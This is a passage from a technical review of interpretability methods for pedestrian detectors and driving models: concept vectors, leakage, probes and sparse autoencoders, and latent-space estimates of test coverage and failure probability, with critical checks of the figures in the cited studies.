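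Feifel concludes from the synthetic images that interpretability doesn't necessarily reduce performance, and the two designs did perform about equally on those images. When each produced 0.1 ghosts per image, the design with concept vectors missed 43 of 2,083 foreground pedestrians and the other missed 47. At one false alarm of any kind per image, the design with concept vectors missed 40 and the other missed 36.

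On real images with real labels, one of the four assigned meanings failed completely. The patches marked as heads had 0.0% overlap with the actual heads, compared with 64% for arms and 67% to 70% for torsos and legs. The detector still missed only 4.9% of people at one false alarm per image, though this was substantially worse than the baseline's 3.9%. A detector can evidently work fairly well while one of its concepts means nothing, as one would expect if the boxes don't depend on the concepts.

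### From synthetic streets to real ones

Body-part labels are expensive to draw by hand, but a simulator produces them automatically. Feifel and his co-authors therefore developed a training method that uses labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, 9,885 and 2,975 of them in the thesis. It has two stages:

1. Train the concept-based detector on the synthetic images alone.
2. Freeze a copy of it and let the copy label the real images. Then train further on the synthetic images with their true labels and the real images with the copy's labels.

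The copy's labels contain mistakes, so the method uses only confident ones. Boxes with scores above 0.6 count as pedestrians, those below 0.1 count as background, and training ignores the rest. For body parts, the method similarly pulls confidently labelled cells closer to their concept vectors. The final detector uses a running average of the weights from the second stage.

Feifel tested the result on real street scenes. Both columns refer to clearly visible people in the foreground, and the overlap is the average IoU between predicted and true body parts:

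| Detector | Training images | Average miss rate | Body-part overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary branch | Synthetic | 19.8% | 47.9% |
| Concept vectors | Synthetic | 17.4% | 60.1% |
| Concept vectors | Synthetic and unlabelled real | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary branch | Labelled real | 3.0% | 74.9% |

The assigned meanings held up better on new data than those of the ordinary branch, but they still weakened a lot. On synthetic test images, the overlap for concept vectors had been 91%. The second stage then halved the miss rate. How much the concept vectors contributed to that is unclear, because the comparison includes no ordinary detector with the same second stage.

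The second stage also creates a safety risk. If the frozen copy gives a real pedestrian a score below 0.1, the method treats that person as background and trains the detector to keep missing them. A systematic weakness learned from the simulator, such as failing to detect wheelchair users because none appear in it, could therefore persist or get worse.

### Is an orderly latent space evidence of safety?

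Feifel and colleagues want the structure to support a safety argument, as documented software does. They borrow from DO-178C, an aviation standard under which developers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. For CSPP they list six requirements, such as "The latent space shall be explicitly structured", and link each to prototypes, layers or lines of code. Feifel adds that a designer who builds in clusters can predict them and check the prediction, but has to guess at the structure of an ordinary network.

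That is a good reason to trust that training did what the designer intended, but a much weaker reason to expect the detector to miss fewer pedestrians. None of the six requirements limits the number of misses, so a detector could fulfil them all and still be dangerous.

The measurements of structure have problems of their own. Feifel's cluster quality compares a, the distance of body-part cells from their concept vector, with b, the distance of background cells:

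CQ = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means good separation. One version of the score uses the median distances. A stricter one uses the 99th percentile for a and the 1st percentile for b, to reflect the worst cells. The thesis reports 0.85 for the median version and 0.91 for the strict one. But a larger a or a smaller b always lowers the score, so the strict score can't exceed the median one. At least one of the figures must be wrong or follow another definition, and an assessor would have to find out which before relying on either.

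On real images, the median version reached 0.83 after the second training stage, almost the same as on synthetic images. The overlap with true body parts was lower, at 67% instead of 91%. The median does not show how poor the results are in the worst half of the cells, where one would look for missed pedestrians.

Feifel also uses a t-test to show that correctly recognised body parts lie at a different average distance from their concept vectors than background does. This argument is nearly circular, because a cell counts as correctly recognised only if it lies within the critical distance.

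Even perfect clusters would not show why the detector missed a pedestrian. Two missed pedestrians might both have legs at distance 0.8 from the leg vector, beyond the critical distance of 0.6, one because low sun dazzled the camera and the other because the person stood in a crowd. In both cases, the engineer learns only that the detector didn't recognise a leg. Feifel's robustness test changed the images' brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, but did not cover glare or crowding. Only the hue change noticeably reduced the strict cluster quality, by 0.11.

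*Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors* instead trains a classifier to judge whether synthetic pedestrians should be detectable, using only factors that make them hard to see, such as occlusion and low contrast. If the detector misses a person the classifier judged detectable, the cause is probably something else, such as a pose missing from the training images.

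A developer with labels for glare could add a concept vector for it, but the loss pushes the cells of each concept away from the vectors of all the others. This suits body parts, since a cell usually shows either a leg or an arm. A cell showing a leg in glare, however, would have to lie close to both the leg and glare vectors, while the loss pushed it away from each. Conditions that overlap would need a different loss or separate parts of the latent space.

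### Attributes of traffic signs and faces

A semantic embedding allows such overlaps because each property has its own coordinate. Brunner and colleagues use their map from latent vectors to traffic-sign attributes to reject any prediction whose attributes match no sign on their list. They also calculate a graded score, the semantic distance

d = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the attributes read from the image and those listed for the predicted sign. A threshold on d then decides which predictions to discard.

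The classifier was right on 99.27% of 12,630 test images, so it made about 92 errors. The semantic distance separated errors from correct predictions almost as well as Monte Carlo dropout, a method that runs the network 100 times with random units switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The semantic distance needs only one run. It also doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, because Brunner and colleagues fit the map after training.

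The check catches only mistakes that produce an invalid combination of attributes. If the hidden layer represents a 60 sign as an 80 sign in every respect, the combination is valid and the prediction passes. Brunner and colleagues also derive the attributes from the class, so every "no overtaking" sign counts as red, even if the paint has faded. The "red" coordinate therefore measures resemblance to signs listed as red, rather than the sign's actual color. Deriving attributes from the class wouldn't work for a pedestrian detector, because all pedestrians belong to one class and would get the same attributes, so somebody would have to label each person.

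ReverseVAE, which Lydia Gauerhof and Nianlong Gu published in 2020, also adds names after training. Gauerhof's thesis, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024), reprints the paper. ReverseVAE reverses the order of a normal variational autoencoder. It starts with a random latent vector, generates an image from it, and trains an encoder to recover the vector. Another network compares the generated images with real ones to keep them realistic.

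To find a direction for smiling, Gauerhof and Gu used photographs of celebrities from CelebA. For each person, they subtracted the average latent vector of the serious pictures from that of the smiling ones, and they averaged these differences over all the people. Adding the result to the latent vector of a serious face produced a smile, and adding a larger multiple of it produced a broader smile. When they didn't compare pictures of the same person, the directions picked up other properties, so adding "blond hair", "heavy makeup" or "pale skin" to a man's face produced a woman's face. A direction for dark clothes, computed from street images without similar care, might also turn day into night.

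The same model flags anomalies by rebuilding an image and measuring the error, on the assumption that it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. Gauerhof and Gu tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST, training on nine digits and treating the tenth as the anomaly. ReverseVAE did better overall than an ordinary variational autoencoder, but it did worse than random guessing when the anomaly was the digit 1. The vertical stroke of a 1 also occurs in 7 and 9, so the model could rebuild it easily. They tried the model only on digits, faces and photographs of house numbers, so it is unknown whether it would notice an unusual pedestrian in a street.

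### When a concept carries more than its label

The unwanted change of sex in those faces happened because the latent direction encoded more than the attribute it was named after. A similar problem, called leakage, occurs in concept bottleneck models, the networks that CB-SLICE analyses. These models make decisions only from named concepts, but the values they compute for those concepts can also encode other information.

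In a hypothetical example, a bottleneck model has to tell real pedestrians from people on advertising posters using the single concept "legs visible". Every picture shows legs, so the correct value is always 1. During training, the network learns to give real people a score of 0.9 and posters a score of 0.6. Both scores correctly indicate legs, and the last layer separates the two groups with a threshold of 0.75. The model therefore relies on some unnamed difference between people and posters, although it appears to recognise pedestrians by their legs. If an engineer corrected a poster's score to 1, the model would report a pedestrian.

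Information theory offers a way to measure this. Let C be the true concept labels, Ĉ the model's scores and Y the correct answer. The leaked information is

I(Y; Ĉ | C)

which is how much the scores reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true labels. If half the pictures are posters, the label reveals nothing and the score reveals everything, so the leakage is one full bit.

Recent work has measured leakage in classifiers, though not in pedestrian detectors. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) tested an information-based measure in controlled synthetic experiments. The measure followed the expected trends, and leakage depended strongly on the number of features and concepts. The estimate's stability depended on the classifier used to compute it, so two assessors could get different values for the same model. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based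 Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a whole vector instead of one score. These models leaked substantially whatever the training settings. That is plausible, since a vector can hold far more extra information than a single number.

However, concept bottleneck models may not need leakage to be accurate. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) measures how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a decision. Its models reached state-of-the-art accuracy on commonly used image datasets using only relevant concepts. This may be harder for street scenes, because any list of concepts for them will be incomplete.

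Unlike most of this work, *Position: In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends leakage. Tolerating leakage has a practical rationale. If the concept list omits glare, a model that can use only the listed concepts may miss people whom a leaky model would find. For a car on the road, finding them matters more than a clean explanation, but the engineer then can't cite the concepts as the reason for the detection.

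An engineer can test a concept bottleneck model by correcting a concept by hand and checking whether the output changes. This test shows little in concept-based pedestrian detection, because the branch that predicts bounding boxes never receives the correction. For example, marking a missed leg as a leg doesn't produce a box.

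## Can meanings be recovered from a network that is already trained?

Most detectors have no body-part vectors or concept bottlenecks, so an engineer has to look for meanings after training. With labelled examples of a property, she can often find a direction in latent space that tracks it. Without labels, she can split the latent vectors into features and try to name them. It is harder to show that the network relies on what she found, because the inputs that activate a feature have so far been a poor guide to its effect on the output.

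Changing one latent dimension at a time rarely reveals what it means. In *On the Road to Clarity*, Roshdi, Petzold and colleagues (2024) tried this on a variational autoencoder that compresses a simulated pedestrian's view of the street into 50 numbers. Changing one or a few numbers barely altered the decoded picture, so they changed blocks of ten instead, using the easiest to interpret of several divisions they had tried. But neighbouring latent dimensions need not be related, and choosing the most interpretable division makes it more likely that a block looks meaningful by chance.

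### Fitting a direction to a labelled concept

Concept analysis starts from labels. An engineer marks where legs appear in a set of images and leaves the detector unchanged. She then fits a small linear model that predicts, from the latent vector z of each cell in a layer's grid, whether the cell shows a leg:

P(leg) = sigmoid(w·z + b)

The weights w give the concept's direction. Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec method works this way. If each cell holds 256 numbers, the linear model has only 257 adjustable values, so the detector must already do most of the processing needed to recognise legs.

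The labels make it possible to find a meaningful direction even when the axes are arbitrary. In the rotated detector from the earlier example, fitting a linear model to brightness measurements would recover the darkness direction, (0.71, 0.71), which lies along neither axis.

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, adapted Net2Vec to object detectors. In one experiment, she compared two copies of the detector SSD, one trained on rendered street scenes and the other on real ones. She fitted linear models for body parts on about 19,000 labelled samples from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. These are the overlaps (IoU) between predicted and labelled body parts in the best layer for each concept:

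| Concept | Detector trained on rendered images | Detector trained on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Leg | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Eye | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Arm | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Ankle | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Nose | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Wrist | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The overlaps are low, but the detectors may still contain the information. Schwalbe derived the body-part labels automatically from marked joints, so they are only approximate, and a layer's grid may be too coarse to outline a wrist. A poor fit can also mean that the linear model was trained badly.

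The thesis argues that more accurate detectors represent body parts better, because the two detectors differ by a factor of about 1.5 in both accuracy and concept scores. But according to the caption of the comparison, the detector trained on real images is more accurate, and it has the lower concept scores. Either the labels are swapped or the more accurate detector represents body parts worse, and two detectors are too few to establish a relationship in either case.

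How well a concept can be recovered depends a lot on the layer. In a segmentation network that Schwalbe tested, the overlap for legs was 0.42 in a late layer and 0.12 in an early one. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) studied two other detectors. They fitted linear models, known as probes, to every layer of the decoder, the part that produces the boxes, and trained them to reproduce the detector's own final predictions. In both detectors, they found that the features changed abruptly from generic to task-specific partway through the decoder. An engineer who looks for a concept in only one layer may therefore miss it.

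### Information that the network may not use

A good fit shows that the layer contains the information, but the detector may ignore it, like the clothing-colour coordinate with a weight of zero. If the last step of the detector is a weighted sum with weights u, an engineer can check this directly. Moving the latent vector a distance ε along a direction v changes the pedestrian score by

ε (u·v)

In the rotated detector, u is (−0.71, −2.12) and the darkness direction is (0.71, 0.71), so one step towards darkness lowers the score by 2. If the score had not changed, the detector would not be using darkness at this step, even if the linear model could read it accurately. In earlier layers, the effect of a step towards darkness can differ from image to image, and the engineer has to run the rest of the network to find it.

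The direction used to read a property from a latent vector can also differ from the direction that changes only that property. Suppose z₁ is darkness, z₂ is occlusion, and a detector stores them as z₁′ = z₁ + z₂ and z₂′ = z₂. Darkness is then z₁′ − z₂′, so the linear model for darkness has weights (1, −1). But darkening a picture by one unit moves its latent vector by (1, 0). If an engineer moves the vector by (1, −1) instead, she adds two units of darkness and removes one of occlusion, and may attribute the combined effect to darkness alone.

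Even a direction that the network doesn't use may help to catch misses. Schwalbe combined concept models with rules such as "a pixel that belongs to an eye also belongs to a person". The rules are fuzzy, so a pixel can satisfy them to some degree between 0 and 1. In one common version of fuzzy logic, the degree is

min(1, 1 − eye + person)

If the concept model gives a pixel a score of 0.9 for an eye and the detector gives it only 0.2 for a person, the rule holds to a degree of 0.3, and a monitor can raise an alarm. Schwalbe tested this on two modern object detectors and found a substantial number of detection errors. Unlike the error analyses described earlier, the monitor needs no human-drawn labels to find a missed person once the concept models are trained. But it can't detect the miss when the inner layers contain no trace of the person either.

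### The detector that seemed to look at legs

Another way to find out what a detector relies on is to hide part of the picture. Galdi and Giot, in *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, compared this with a heatmap method called Ablation-CAM. It switches off the channels of an inner layer in turn, records how far the detection score falls, and uses the results to weight the channels in a map of the image. They ran a pedestrian detector on drone footage of a university campus, and the average heatmap was brightest at the legs. They then covered parts of each pedestrian with a patch of that part's average colour:

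| Hidden part | Average precision | Pedestrians found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 57.4% |
| Head (top eighth) | 82.0% | 55.1% |
| Legs (bottom quarter) | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| Lower half | 68.4% | 49.7% |
| Upper half | 35.3% | 30.2% |

Hiding the upper half did far more damage than hiding the lower half with a patch of the same size. Anyone relying on the heatmap would have expected the opposite, and might have collected training images of people with hidden legs when hidden torsos were the bigger problem.

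The right-hand column is safer to use. Average precision normally can't exceed the share of pedestrians found, so the study must have calculated it in an unusual way. The body parts are in the same order in both columns. A flat patch also looks different from a parked car or a hedge, so the size of the effect may differ on the road.

Galdi and Giot also arranged the pedestrians in a large grid, using CLIP features and colour histograms to place similar ones next to each other. They found areas of bright sunlight, dark clothing and people seen from behind. They describe this as the organisation of the detector's representation space, but the grid mainly reflects similarity in CLIP features and colour. In one version they kept only the pixels that the heatmap marked as important, so the detector influenced that grid indirectly.

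### Splitting latent vectors into features

Concept analysis finds only what someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each latent vector as a short list of active features, each with its own direction. In the usual notation, x is now the latent vector, with d coordinates, and z is the list of m feature values. An encoder E computes z from x, and a dictionary D, with one direction per feature, turns z back into an approximation of x:

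x ≈ Dz, with z = E(x)

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − Dz‖². Without a constraint on z, the features could be any mixture of the original coordinates, so the common "top-k" version sets all but the k largest values in z to zero. The dictionary usually has more features than the layer has dimensions, to allow for superposition.

The choice of k can change the description. In the toy layer where umbrella, pushchair and reflective vest shared two dimensions, someone with an umbrella and a pushchair had the latent vector (1, 0). A suitable encoder can describe this vector exactly as one umbrella plus one pushchair when k = 2, but when k = 1 its best description is half an umbrella or half a pushchair.

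Some features, called dead features, are never in the top k for any image and waste space in the dictionary. A common remedy is an extra loss term that revives features that have been inactive for many training steps.

The features that sparse autoencoders find are often easier to interpret than a network's original dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports that training sparse autoencoders on models such as CLIP made single units significantly more monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one kind of thing. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that many features of a robot-control network kept one meaning in episodes not used to fit the autoencoder.

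There is less evidence for object detectors. Nandigramwar and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on detectors that combine vision and language, and found both interpretable concepts and spurious correlations. But these detectors are still poor at finding pedestrians. The best one in the study, Grounding DINO, had an average precision of 22% on EuroCity Persons, a dataset of street scenes, compared with 66% for an ordinary detector trained on that dataset. Features found in such models may not carry over to the detectors that carmakers would use.

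### How a feature gets its name

The autoencoder's features have only numbers, so people have to name them, usually by looking at the images in which each feature is most active. If these all show a red traffic light, people call it the "red light" feature. But the feature may also respond more weakly to thousands of pictures of brake lights, which never appear among the top images. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) adds that this way of naming works only when a feature responds to a particular place in the image, and may fail when the response depends on the whole scene.

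Heatmaps for single features can mislead too. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) explain in *Driving the Wrong Way* that a feature may encode lighting, weather or the car's own speed, none of which has a location in the picture. A feature may even respond to everything except a certain object, but only when that object is present. They conclude that a complete dictionary with a clear meaning for every feature is generally not feasible.

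*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats sparse autoencoder features as hypotheses to test with controlled experiments. That seems right for safety work, because people often wrote convincing but wrong descriptions of the groups of inputs on which a network performs poorly.

A dictionary can also lack features for rare things such as wheelchairs, because leaving them out barely raises the average reconstruction error.

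### Removing three features from a driving model

Motzkus and Bernhard went further and edited a network's features. They worked with end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. One of these, GTRS, scores many candidate paths and picks the best, with separate outputs for criteria such as collisions, traffic lights and progress. They inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring step. It has 256 features, of which up to 64 are active at a time.

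To find out which features affect which scores, they replaced a feature's value with its average over the dataset and measured how far each score moved:

influence of feature i on score h = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

A feature that responds to a car close ahead influenced every score. This is desirable for collisions and progress, but the feature also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model has learned to treat a close car as evidence of a light because cars tend to queue at lights. An engineer can test this, for example with a red light and no car ahead. The model scores 0.999 out of 1 on traffic lights, but the benchmark also gives full marks when there is no light in the scene, so that score may hide failures at actual lights.

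They then set three features permanently to zero and tested the model again on the driving benchmark NAVSIM:

| Score (higher is better) | With the autoencoder | After removing three features |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
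| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score is also higher than the 0.524 of the original model without an autoencoder. The gain is large for an edit that needs no retraining, and it shows that the features affect how the model drives. It is weaker evidence that the three features caused errors, because progress fell by a sixth, and a model that drives more cautiously tends to have fewer collisions whatever the reason for its caution.

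The way they chose the features adds to the doubt. They picked one because it had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two because they correlated closely with the first and also influenced several scores. They don't report using separate data to choose the features and to measure the improvement. If they used the same scenes for both, part of the gain may not carry over to new scenes. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, avoids this problem by ranking features on one set of data and evaluating them on another.

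The score also depends on the autoencoder itself. Five top-k versions of different sizes scored between 0.418 and 0.552 with no features removed, so the largest beat the original model. A fair test would also remove many random sets of three features to see how often the score rises by 0.1, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't report one.

These scores also show that an autoencoder can reproduce nearly all the variation in the latent vectors and still lose information that is important for driving. The autoencoder with 256 features reproduced 99.5% of the variation, yet inserting it lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.497. A version with half as many features reproduced 98.1% and scored only 0.418.

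The most successful edit in the study didn't depend on naming features. Motzkus and Bernhard found the three features they removed through their influence on the scores, and they give no meaning for any of them. Another useful finding didn't depend on names either. When they removed the rear camera's image from the input to iPad, the other model they studied, none of the features changed, which suggests that the model doesn't use that camera.

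### Route intent and added pedestrians

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built and studied a smaller driving model. Its inputs are the front camera image, the car's recent motion and the route intent (go straight, left or right). They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer of the model, with as many features as the layer has dimensions (384). They then grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes.

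Four clusters emerged: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy. The model receives the intent as an input, so this result shows only that the information is still present in an orderly form at the last layer. The classes are also unbalanced. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. Combined with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often.

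To find out how much the features depend on the image, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the model, each with all three intents and two kinds of recent motion. They then divided up the variation in the features:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Intent alone | 26.1% |
| Recent motion alone | 24.0% |
| Intent and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the others | 18.5% |

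About two thirds of the variation therefore had nothing to do with the image. The shares depend on the experiment's design, which paired every image with every intent, even a left turn where the street had none. On ordinary drives, where most intents are "straight", the image would probably account for more of the variation.

They also used an image generator to turn green lights red, add stop signs, or add pedestrians (in 145 scenes), while keeping intent and motion the same. Any change in the features must come from the edited image, though not necessarily from the added pedestrian. In one failed stop-sign edit, the generator also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In another case, it put the pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path.

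If a feature becomes more active when a pedestrian appears, and the model uses it to react to pedestrians, then raising the feature by hand should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues tested this for the features that had responded most to the three kinds of edit. The effect on braking was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the effect.

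Some features did control the car reliably. Raising feature 137 consistently increased braking in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. The feature belongs to the cluster for fast straight driving, so an engineer who named it after its cluster might have expected it to make the car go faster. The mismatch may be harmless, since a car brakes hardest when it is moving fast, but the engineer could not learn from the name that raising the feature makes the car brake.

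The same problem appeared across the whole dictionary. For each feature, the study compared its correlation with the car's behaviour in ordinary scenes with the effect of raising it. The correlation and the effect had the same direction for 57% of features for braking and only 40% for curvature. This is a warning for error analysis in general, because a feature that is active in most missed-pedestrian images may play no part in causing the misses.

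The features were somewhat useful even without names. A small add-on network that used them to correct the model's choice of path reduced the average position error by 3.4%, or about 5 centimetres. The same add-on reduced the error by 2.7% when it used the raw latent vectors, so splitting the vectors into features removed about one more centimetre of error.

### Would another training run find the same features?

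The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend surprisingly strongly on the random weights it starts training from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across the seeds. Top-k autoencoders depended more on the seed than an older type that penalises the sum of the feature values. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the latent space, but should not be treated as a complete list of what the network uses.

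Both driving studies used top-k autoencoders, and neither reports a repeat with another seed. The 30% figure may not apply to driving models with a few hundred features, but until someone checks, feature 137 or the three removed features could be products of one particular run. Good performance doesn't rule this out, because functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility", according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

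Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the latent vectors and predict the model's output, while each unstable one had little effect. Many unstable features came from a small group of dimensions that recurred in every run, but each run divided the group differently. This resembles the rotated detector, where the plane of darkness and occlusion stayed the same but its axes changed.

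An engineer could therefore train several autoencoders and work only with the features that recur. But in the language models that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, the features that did not recur were mostly rarely active. If the same is true of detectors, discarding such features could make the analysis less useful for safety by removing those for wheelchairs or handcarts.

Labelled concepts are easier to track across detector updates than unnamed features. An engineer who has kept her labelled images of legs can fit a new direction in the updated network and compare its accuracy with the old direction's. To track an unnamed feature, she has to look for a feature in the new network that is active on the same inputs, and there may not be one.

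## Can test coverage or failure probability be measured in latent space?

Engineers can also use a latent space to measure test coverage and estimate failure probability without knowing what its dimensions mean. They divide the space into regions, check which regions the test images reach, and combine the regions' failure rates into an overall estimate. The estimate is reliable only if the detector performs similarly on inputs in the same region, and closeness in a compressed latent space is a poor guarantee of that.

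### Adding up failure rates cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They use the slice formula, but their slices are small, nameless cells of the input space:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Opᵢ is the share of operating inputs that fall into cell i, and λᵢ is the failure rate there. They demonstrate the method on a toy task, in which a classifier sorts points in a square with sides of length 1:

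1. Divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell have the same true class. The closest pair of points with different classes suggested a width of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often operation visits each cell. To do this, put a small bell-shaped bump on every collected data point, average the bumps, and multiply the height at the cell's centre by the cell's area.
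3. Draw random points in each cell, run the classifier on them, and count the wrong answers.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products, and carry the uncertainty of both into the total.

The estimated failure rate was 0.49%, with a 97.5% upper bound only slightly higher, but the classifier misclassified 1.8% of the test points. The reported bound looks too low, since the formula and the reported variance give about 0.9%. Even that is only half the measured error.

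Step 3 may explain much of the gap. Nobody knows the true class in a cell without data, so Dong and colleagues assume that the class the classifier predicts most often there is correct. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the cell gets a failure rate of zero. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions, which are the systematic weaknesses a safety engineer is looking for.

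### From cells to balls around images

Testing every cell of an image space is impossible. Each colour image in the underwater-robot study contains 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, and even 256 dimensions give far too many cells to test.

For images, Dong and colleagues therefore test only small neighbourhoods of existing data. A variational autoencoder compresses each image, in the underwater study to just eight numbers, and the bumps from step 2 give the density of images around each compressed point. The decoder turns the point back into a picture. Around this picture they form a ball, which contains every image that differs from it by at most a set amount at each pixel. They pick k balls at random, estimate the failure rate λᵢ in each, and weight it by the density wᵢ:

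λ ≈ Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This makes the calculation feasible but adds several errors. The stated uncertainty covers only the choice of balls, on the assumption that errors in the densities and individual failure rates are negligible. The balls also contain little of the variation that matters on a road. When a pedestrian turns sideways, many pixels change by a large amount and the image falls outside the ball, so the test mainly measures sensitivity to faint noise.

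A ball can contain images with different correct answers. The underwater study used a radius of 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Someone in dark clothes at night may differ from the road behind them by less than that at every pixel. In that case, the ball around an image of the empty road also contains the image with the person, and the method treats "no pedestrian" as correct for both.

The weights cause a further problem. Dong and colleagues assume that their dataset mirrors operation, in which case a random choice of images already picks common scenes more often. Weighting by density counts their frequency a second time. Suppose 90% of images show daylight and 10% night, both kinds take up equal volumes of latent space, and the detector fails on 1% by day and 20% by night. The true failure rate is 2.9%. In a random sample, daylight balls are nine times as common, and each also gets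 nine times the weight, so the formula gives

(81 × 1% + 1 × 20%) / 82 ≈ 1.2%

The unweighted average, which the study reports for comparison, would be correct here. On handwritten digits, the weighted estimate was much lower than the unweighted one.

### Estimating what the car will meet

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, use a similar density to decide where to test. The density at a point z is the average height there of the clouds that a variational autoencoder assigns to the n images, with mean μᵢ and spread σᵢ for image i:

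p(z) ≈ (1/n) · Σ N(z; μᵢ, σᵢ)

To check this estimate, they drew points from it, decoded them, and compared the pictures with the training images using the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. The distance was 0.4 for handwritten digits and 1.0 for photographs of house numbers, compared with 13.7 and 141 for points drawn evenly from the latent space. The estimate therefore picks out plausible images. But this measure compares only averages and spreads, so it can't show whether rare scenes have the right frequency. The clouds also come from training images, which developers often balance on purpose, so the density may be far from how often scenes occur on real roads.

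Their method multiplies the density by an indicator of how easily small changes might fool the classifier, and starts its tests from the images with the highest product. On five datasets, the chosen images came from regions 3 to 12 times as dense as random ones. This is a sensible way to find failures that will occur often, but it steers testing away from wheelchair users and anyone else who appears rarely.

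### Classes defined by the network's output

A German-Danish proposal for driverless freight trains groups images without relying on distance. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, divide the images that a network recognises as obstacles into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network's output stays constant. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also separate classes by type of obstacle and by whether the network is right, so some classes consist entirely of misses.

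The test then resembles collecting a full set of picture cards. The engineer draws random obstacle images until every known class has appeared. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − Π (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

For ten equally likely classes, that is about 29 draws. To look for an overlooked class, the engineer adds an imaginary one with a small probability and calculates how many draws should reveal it. If no new class appears in those draws, she concludes that such a class probably doesn't exist. Peleska and colleagues cautiously assume that the network misses everything in an overlooked class, and add its remaining probability to the measured miss probability.

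Gleirscher and colleagues chose this approach because direct sampling needs too many images to demonstrate a very low error rate. But this approach needs just as many for classes the engineer has overlooked. By the 3/n bound, a class containing one obstacle in 10,000 still has a 5% chance of never appearing in 30,000 draws, however well she knows the other classes. She can use the known classes to confirm that the test has exercised each part of the network's behaviour that she has identified. Peleska and colleagues derive the classes from coarser groups called clusters. They tried their way of finding clusters only on a small network for handwritten digits, because no public image collection of railway obstacles existed.

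### Six channels and one hard slice

The proposal reaches a very low failure rate through redundancy. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing or a differently trained network. The module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train has three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track, so it fails to brake only if all six channels miss the obstacle.

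Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, independently of the others, and that an obstacle or degraded input occurs twice a day. The rate of undetected obstacles is then

(2/24) × (0.04 × 0.04)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 300 times as high. They conclude from this that camera-based obstacle detection can already be safe enough for freight trains at up to 120 km/h.

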